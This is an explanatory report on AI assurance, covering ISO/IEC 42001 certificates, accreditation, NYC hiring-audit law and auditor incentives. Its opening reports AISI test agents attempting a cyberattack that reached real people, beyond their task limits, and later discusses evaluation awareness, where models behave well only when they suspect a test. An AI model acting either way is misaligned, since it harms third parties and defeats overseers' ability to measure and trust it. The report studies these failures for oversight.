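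AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber filters, both common practice in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. METR had found a similar problem with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But some agents in AISI's tests misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

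Nobody monitored the test as it ran. The actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected them three days later. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. Days earlier, the Network to which AISI belongs had published advice to disable internet access where it isn't essential, mainly because it was concerned that models might look up the answers.

The incident put AISI in the position of the companies it tests. It investigated itself and wrote the account, in which it called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". AISI was candid about several failures, but the account is still a first-party disclosure. AISI said it intended to have METR independently review the incident, and the two were still discussing the review's scope. The scope matters for the same reason as it did at OpenAI. A review of the agents' behaviour alone would leave out AISI's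 decision to allow internet access and the missing monitoring.

AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. An accreditation scheme for AI testers could require such controls in advance and inspect them, as oversight bodies do for laboratories that handle dangerous materials.

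### When a model recognises the test

AISI could not be sure whether the agent believed it was acting in the real world. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation might attack more freely than it otherwise would, and the test would then overstate how readily it would attack in the real world.

In October, AISI followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Researchers can study such a question by repeating a test and telling the model that the target is real. If the model attacks just as often, the belief that nobody could get hurt was probably not its only reason for attacking, though it might not have believed that the target was real. Asking a model whether an attack would be wrong is a weaker check, since it could give the right answer and still attack.

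A model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes a favourable result hard to interpret. If a newer model attacked less often in the same test, it might be safer, or it might behave well mainly when it suspects it is being tested.

Suppose that a model recognises 80% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the situations it treats as real. Its attack rate in testing will be 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, while its rate in real use could be 10%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured rate will fall to 0.5%, even though its rate in real use is unchanged.

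An evaluator can look separately at the runs in which the model did not mention a test. This helps only if models mention their suspicions, and the Network warns that a model may recognise a test without doing so. The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness they observe and discuss how it might affect the result. In its research on whether models would sabotage safety work, AISI lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation that may undermine the reliability of its results.

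More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they can be dangerous. Access to the open internet made AISI's July test more like a real attack, but it also let the agents reach real people. AISI now wants to restrict internet access while keeping its tests realistic. If a model can recognize a test by these restrictions, a good result could be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

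## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the accreditation of auditors

Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI assessor, the firms that certify how companies manage their AI. These firms audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 but don't test its models. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023.

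A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run part of its work. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company writes an AI policy, decides who is responsible for what, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping logs and recording where data came from. The company explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

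For the invented test Y, an auditor would therefore ask whether the company had a procedure for setting the 70% limit and whether staff followed it, but would leave the choice of limit and test to the company.

### From the company to the accreditation body

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024. AWS said the certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

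The certifier was Schellman, a US assessment firm. In the first stage of a certifier's initial audit, auditors read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision, and the company has to correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a certificate runs for three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025, and the auditors reported no failures to meet the standard.

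AWS's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* also states that Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US member of the International Accreditation Forum. ANAB judges certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. ANAB's assessors review a certifier's files and watch the certifier's auditors at work. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another and agree to accept each other's decisions, so a customer in Japan can rely on a certificate from a firm that ANAB accredited.

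| Who is checked? | Who checks? | How often? | What can the checker withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Schellman | Every year, with a full audit every three years | The certificate, or part of its scope |
| Schellman | ANAB | At least every two years, with a full reassessment within five | The accreditation |
| ANAB | Accreditation bodies from other countries | About every four years | International recognition |

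Each body can punish only the one directly below it. If ANAB found that Schellman had audited AWS badly, it could suspend Schellman's accreditation or demand a correction, but could not cancel AWS's certificate. A customer who doubts a certificate can complain to the certifier, then to the accreditation body.

This is more supervision than METR or AISI has for its model tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids a certifier from helping to design the management system it will audit. But the company still chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier can choose among accreditation bodies. Microsoft (2025) obtained the certificate for its Copilot assistant from Mastermind, a firm accredited by a different US body, the International Accreditation Service. Under mutual recognition, customers are supposed to treat the two routes as equal, but they have little way to check whether one is easier.

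The rules for AI certifiers also arrived late. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its certificate. Until then, certifiers relied on the general rules and any AI requirements set by their accreditation body. The new standard's public contents list includes sections on conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need and the suspension of certificates, and a compulsory annex on how much time an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from Britain's national standards body, explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market. Minimum audit times matter because certifiers that compete on price would otherwise be tempted to cut the hours.

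### What the certificate covers

In October 2025 the certifier A-LIGN (2025) certified that the management system supporting Automation Anywhere's AI-based products meets ISO/IEC 42001. The company develops AI agents and other software for automating office work. The certificate's scope includes "custom homegrown models and third party LLMs" (large language models). The company gets the third-party models through services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and AWS's Bedrock.

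Bedrock has its own certificate and offers Anthropic's Claude among its models. Anthropic is certified too. A customer could therefore use Claude inside an Automation Anywhere product, with three certified companies in the chain. The three certificates would show that each company had a system for managing its part of the risk, but not how Claude had scored on any safety test. Knowing that such a system exists is still useful to a buyer, because a company without one may not notice when a model it depends on changes.

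The wording of the scope matters because the company proposes it. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, states that its certification covers only the management system supporting its AI. Anthropic (2025) was less precise when it announced its certificate, listing "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as a key element of its framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that Anthropic has a process for testing and follows it, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that Schellman, which certified Anthropic as well, had checked how Claude behaves. Neither the announcement nor the public entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the scope. Anthropic keeps the certificate itself in its online Trust Center.

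Announcements and news coverage can present the certification of a management system as certification of a model. IBM announced certification for "the AI Management System (AIMS) of IBM Granite", its family of open-weight models, and in the next sentence wrote that the certification applies to the models. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then reported that the models "are ISO 42001 certified", although ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test of models.

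Certificates are also a poor basis for comparing developers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which of its business products fall under three security and privacy audits, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. A buyer who compares this list with Anthropic's is comparing audits of different things, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI's models are less safe than Anthropic's.

### How a certificate can fail

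Auditors have time to examine only some of a company's records. Suppose a company has 200 AI projects and skipped the required impact assessment for 20 of them. If an auditor picks ten projects at random, the chance of finding none of the 20 is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191)

or about 34%. An honest and competent auditor would miss the problem in one audit out of three. A larger sample helps: with 30 projects, the chance falls to about 3%. An audit without findings, like AWS's, is therefore better evidence if readers know how much the auditors looked at, and certificates do not usually include that.

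Some certifiers acknowledge the limits of certification in writing. EY CertifyPoint certified Google under ISO 9001, a similar standard for quality management. In the certificate's small print, it cites the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Companies rarely repeat such disclaimers in their announcements.

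E Com Security Solutions, which helps companies prepare for audits, advertises that every client it has guided to ISO/IEC 42001 gained certification at the first attempt, and that the work typically takes two weeks, from the first assessment to support during the certifier's audit. A consultant may have a perfect record because it stops unready clients from applying. But a two-week-old management system has produced hardly any records, so an auditor can see what the company plans to do but very little of what it does.

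A certificate is informative only if badly run companies often fail to get one. Suppose that half of all applicants manage their AI well, and that certifiers pass 95% of these and 80% of the rest. Among certified companies, the share that manage AI well is then

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80)

or 54%, barely better than the 50% among all applicants. If certifiers passed only 20% of the badly run companies, the share would be 83%. Public directories don't help with this. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone check that a certificate is valid, which guards against forgeries, but a list of successful clients cannot show how many applicants failed.

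A company can also deceive its certifier. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. This was a medical case under different rules, but an AI auditor who reads a company's testing procedure and never runs a test could be deceived in a similar way.

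Even without deception, it is uncertain how much a good process improves the product. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audits of a company's processes from audits of what its technology does, and argue that each gives an incomplete picture. Their assessment combines the two, with interviews for everyone from managers to affected people and a rubric for rating both the process and the results. They interviewed six experts about the assessment and tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The early results were encouraging but cover only two systems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between good processes and good outcomes and have not tried to prove it.

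### Why testing laboratories are different

Laboratories that test products are accredited under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An accredited laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, such as measuring the lead in paint. It has to show that its method works, estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, compare them with those of other laboratories.

In one common comparison, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and gives each a score:

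z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 has to find out what went wrong. Suppose several AI testers ran the same benchmark on the same open-weight model, with a reference value of 62% and an acceptable spread of three points. A tester that reported 50% would have a z-score of −4. The comparison would quickly expose a harness that cut the model off before it answered, like the one with the line-break fault.

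Open-weight models suit comparisons between testers because every tester can have an identical copy, whereas the provider of a closed model can change it between tests. Agreement between testers would show only that they had run the benchmark in the same way, and the benchmark itself could be bad. A laboratory accredited to run the uncorrected version of FrontierMath could have followed the method perfectly and still reported misleading scores.

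Test methods are harder to keep stable for AI than for paint. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing requires a test to follow a "specified, repeatable" procedure, but lists reasons why this is often difficult with AI. Evaluators may be unable to specify or hold constant the conditions that matter, their findings are often probabilities, and results go out of date as systems and their surroundings change. Accreditation bodies can let a laboratory adapt its methods to some extent without a new assessment each time. That might help with a new version of a benchmark, but less with a new kind of danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

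### NIST's drafts

NIST's planned standard will not solve this problem soon. It is meant as a general framework to help organisations decide what to test and how, and it will leave out detailed methods because the field is "developing too rapidly". NIST wants to submit a finished draft to the US committee that contributes to ISO and IEC's work on AI. If ISO and IEC take it up, experts from other countries can change it, and NIST will have no special control over the result. In July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for the testing standard. A companion draft on what developers should publish about models and datasets was further along and open for comments until September.

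In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models and recommended basing it on practices described in its own reports. It contrasted these models with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The software takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so its makers can specify in advance what to test. Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. The technical argument is sound, but the recommendation would also give the companies' existing practices the authority of a standard. The Forum also asked whether the standard would cover certification tests as well as development tests, which have different aims. A certifier has to treat every applicant alike, so it can't change a test halfway through, as a developer looking for faults can.

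Other NIST drafts deal with parts of the subject:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on how to run benchmarks, and conceded that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".
- A statistical report from NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can often estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely.
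- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals.
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked in November for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that people get from a model.

These documents support conflicting approaches. A hospital that designs its own assessment will learn more about how a system performs there, but its result will be hard to compare with anyone else's, and accreditation works best when many laboratories run the same test.

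### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A SOC 2 examination is an accounting firm's review of how a company protects its customers' data and keeps its service running, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a "Type 2" examination, which OpenAI has for its main business products, the accountants test whether the company's controls worked over a period, often several months. Their report describes the tests and their results, so a customer who is allowed to read it learns more than from a one-page certificate. But a company with excellent data security can still have an AI agent that gives customers wrong refunds. A newer private scheme tries to combine the audit of a company with tests of its product.

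AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, this adds technical tests of the agents, which assessors repeat every quarter.

Retesting every quarter is an improvement on an annual audit. If a company makes a harmful change to an agent on a random day, the change goes untested for six months on average with annual audits, but only about six weeks with quarterly tests. Six weeks is still a long time for a product that may change every few days. A company could close much of this gap by also retesting whenever it changes the model, the agent's instructions or its tools.

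Testing more often helps only if the tests are good, because an agent could pass the same weak test four times a year. A buyer would need to know which attacks and tasks the assessors tried, how often the agent failed, and the highest failure rate allowed for certification.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in companies buying more of it. She also praised IBM's certificate as "a major milestone". But her article calls for all assessors, including her own firm, to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She also argues that testing a model and auditing a company require different expertise, and that neither kind qualifies someone to assess every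 part of an AI system. An accounting firm with an impeccable record on SOC 2 would therefore have to show that it can test an agent.

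## New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain software to pick job candidates have had to get it audited for racial and sex bias every year and publish a summary. Local Law 144, which imposes this requirement, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It therefore offers early evidence of what happens when an AI audit is compulsory, unlike voluntary certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

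### Who needs an audit

The New York City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. The law applies to tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations:

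- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the output counts for more than any other factor
- the output overrules a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter

Suppose two employers use the same software to score CVs. The first gives the software's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's score 40%, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one because it weights the two scores equally. Applicants can't see the weights and have no formal way under the law to challenge an employer's view of whether it is covered.

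A covered employer must post the date of the latest audit, the source of the data, and the results for each group. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer hires the auditor, and auditors don't need accreditation of the kind Schellman has from ANAB. The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the tool from a vendor that holds most of the data.

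Local Law 144 does not set a minimum audit result, so an employer can publish a very poor one and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

Every audit has to report the same number for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer can sometimes justify a ratio below that threshold.

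The ratio does not show whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.0 if there were enough applicants, but it would not help an employer identify better candidates. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability.

Many tools score candidates and let the employer set the cutoff. For these tools, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men do, giving a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4% / 16%, or 0.25, which the published audit would not show.

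Employers may also pool their data with that of others who use the same tool:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Pooled data | 530 of 1,100 | 550 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

The first employer could post the pooled result as long as it had contributed its own data. Pooling helps small employers that may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, but it can hide a problem at the employer a candidate is applying to.

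A single selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In DCWP's own worked example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but the smallest minorities often get no ratio.

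Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the calculation excludes them. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.9, and that another 20 applicants, all women, did not give their sex. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's actual rate would be 45/120 and the ratio 0.75. If it selected all 20, women would have a higher rate than men.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) applied this kind of calculation to real audits. The team gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 83% of them lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the unlikely worst case that all those applicants belonged to one group. When the team assumed instead that those applicants resembled the others in race and sex,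 the share fell to 28%.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates and large providers of internships. Acting as determined job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked all the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

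Researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Their list of employers included ones already known from an earlier search for audits, which may have raised the count.

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study does not support this. An employer without an audit on its website might:

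- not use such a tool
- use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it
- be waiting for an auditor
- have an audit and be hiding it
- have posted the audit where the students did not find it

Only some of the missing audits are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which. The 18 employers that posted audits would represent full compliance if only 18 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 10% compliance if 180 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The replies also revealed two published audits that the students had missed, so even trained searchers could overlook one.

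The definition of a covered tool was narrower than campaigners had wanted. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts and on public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups had asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Vendors and employers wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it. Several auditors said that clients' first question was whether they needed an audit.

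### Audits that never appeared

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of this difference comes from counting audits instead of individual ratios. An audit that covers every group and combination can easily contain 23 ratios, and if each had a 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such audits would have at least one.

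The published audits also probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many tools, and perhaps most, have an impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, for at least one group. One New York employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

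Under the law, the employers whose audits the public most needs to see, those with bad results, have the most reason to keep them private. An employer fined for one violation every day would owe at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), and it may doubt that the city will ever fine it. Publishing a bad result could give a federal regulator or a rejected candidate evidence for a much larger discrimination case.

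### What auditors could see

The rules specify the formula in detail but leave much of the audit open. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must decide for themselves how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Vendors often held the data auditors needed, but the law did not require them to share it. Some auditors found that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers blocked access. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance barely covered sampling, so a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors reported that some people in the field still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women.

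Auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some refused to advise the companies they audited, while others thought that working closely with a client improved the audit. A few employers had another of their own departments do the audit and considered that independent, although DCWP's rule excludes an employer's employees.

When an employer has too little data of its own, an auditor may use "test data", as 16% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did. At least one auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Readers can learn almost nothing from such a test about how the tool treats real people, but the resulting table of impact ratios looks like any other. One firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

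### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller found that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer. (They write for DCI, a firm that conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

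DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. One company may account for several of these, but DCWP's low count is still hard to trust because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

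The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published something. DCWP was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply. The lists would not have included an employer that had hidden a bad audit or never commissioned one.

Months before the review came out, DCWP's commissioner had described much the same limits to the City Council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said it had received few complaints.

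The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why it got so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But DCWP waits for complaints and rarely receives the ones people try to make, so it would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

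Sources disagree on whether DCWP could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller found that it could but rarely did.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, and DCWP also got a new commissioner. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists discrimination by AI among the issues the agency may pursue, but the agency's first initiatives concerned consumer fees and subscriptions. In August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still named the Comptroller's review as the notable development under Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirement.

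### The case for a flawed first attempt

The journalist Hilke Schellmann, quoted in SHRM's *New York City AI Law*, called the law "absolutely toothless". Many auditors are less critical of it. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but without which "none of the other pancakes would be better."

Local Law 144 did give every auditor the same formula and list of groups, whereas published benchmark scores often come without the settings needed to compare them. This let Gerchick and colleagues combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset. Even so, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under DCWP's definition because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors had chosen different comparison groups, so readers comparing two audits also have to check the underlying rates.

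The law also created a market for audits and related services. Firms now help employers prepare their data, give legal advice or certify that someone else's audit was done properly. Some firms told Groves and colleagues that this wider advice earned them more than helping with the audits. The audit firm Eticas built software to automate much of the audit work, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Competition may make audits cheaper, but the law doesn't reward an auditor for finding more bias than a rival would.

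Some employers changed their practices. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and auditors said some clients had written down how their software worked for the first time. It is unknown whether candidates are better off. Nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software, so a candidate can't tell whether asking for a human decision would help.

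Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want every audit in one public repository. The city could go further and require employers that use such a system but consider themselves exempt to file a short statement explaining why. DCWP would then have a list of companies to check. Any employer that filed neither an audit nor a statement would either not be using such a system or be breaking the law.

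## A field experiment on who pays the auditor

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software, just as AWS chooses and pays its certifier. Under this arrangement, known as "auditee pays", auditors may be lenient with clients who can replace them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed the arrangement for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

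### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat introduced outside pollution audits in 1996. Each plant chose an audit firm and negotiated its fee, and the firm measured the plant's air and water pollution for the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors who reported high readings could lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and they saved money if they made up readings instead of taking them.

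In 2009 the regulator, which had come to doubt the reports, asked researchers for help. The team took 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and used a lottery to move 233 of them to a new system. It changed four things:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, because the team assigned them at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks, and the auditors knew about them.
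- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

The engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 41% met it in the repeat readings. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, which is suspicious even without the repeat readings, since accurate readings would have fallen on both sides of it.

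Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The plants also cut their emissions by 28%, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The team took its own emissions measurements, so this result does not depend on the auditors' honesty. A lottery had sorted the plants, so the difference cannot be due to cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors.

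### Which change mattered

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks at the same time. Fear of a back-check might have kept auditors honest even if their clients had still been paying them. The fixed fee may also have left auditors more money for careful work than competitive bidding would have. Comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of pay for accuracy either, because auditors already had a year's experience of back-checks when it started. Testing every combination of the first three changes would have required eight groups of about 59 plants instead of two groups of more than 230.

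Gujarat later adopted a version of the reform for the whole state. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. Companies are therefore paying for their own audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price. That may be enough to keep the audits accurate, because paying an auditor gives a company little influence if it can't switch to another. This is a guess, since J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of the statewide audits.

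### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing has no experiment like this one, but it has a famous failure in Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using partnerships to hide its true finances. Enron's own investigation, reported in CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $5.7 million for work that included advice on how to account for the partnerships. Andersen then had to audit the resulting accounts.

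Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. According to documents described by Fox News (2015), Andersen staff discussed the Enron finance chief's conflicts of interest at a meeting in February 2001. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that they could manage the risks. CFO magazine reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the suggestion that the money had made the firm less vigilant. The case shows an auditor weighing a client's fees against that client's risks, but it is much weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody can rerun the Enron audits with a differently paid auditor.

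In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

Congressional investigators had criticised the auditing profession's "poor self-governance", according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

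### What the PCAOB's inspections find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Its inspectors read parts of the files from some of each firm's audits. The most widely used result is the share of these audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below for all firms come from the PCAOB, and the rest come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

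| Audits with too little evidence | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

More than 20 years after Enron, inspectors were still finding serious gaps in over a third of the audits they examined. This does not mean that a third of company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky. Inspectors also often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures. Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, who measured the smoke again, the PCAOB's inspectors check the auditor's work without going back to the company's books.

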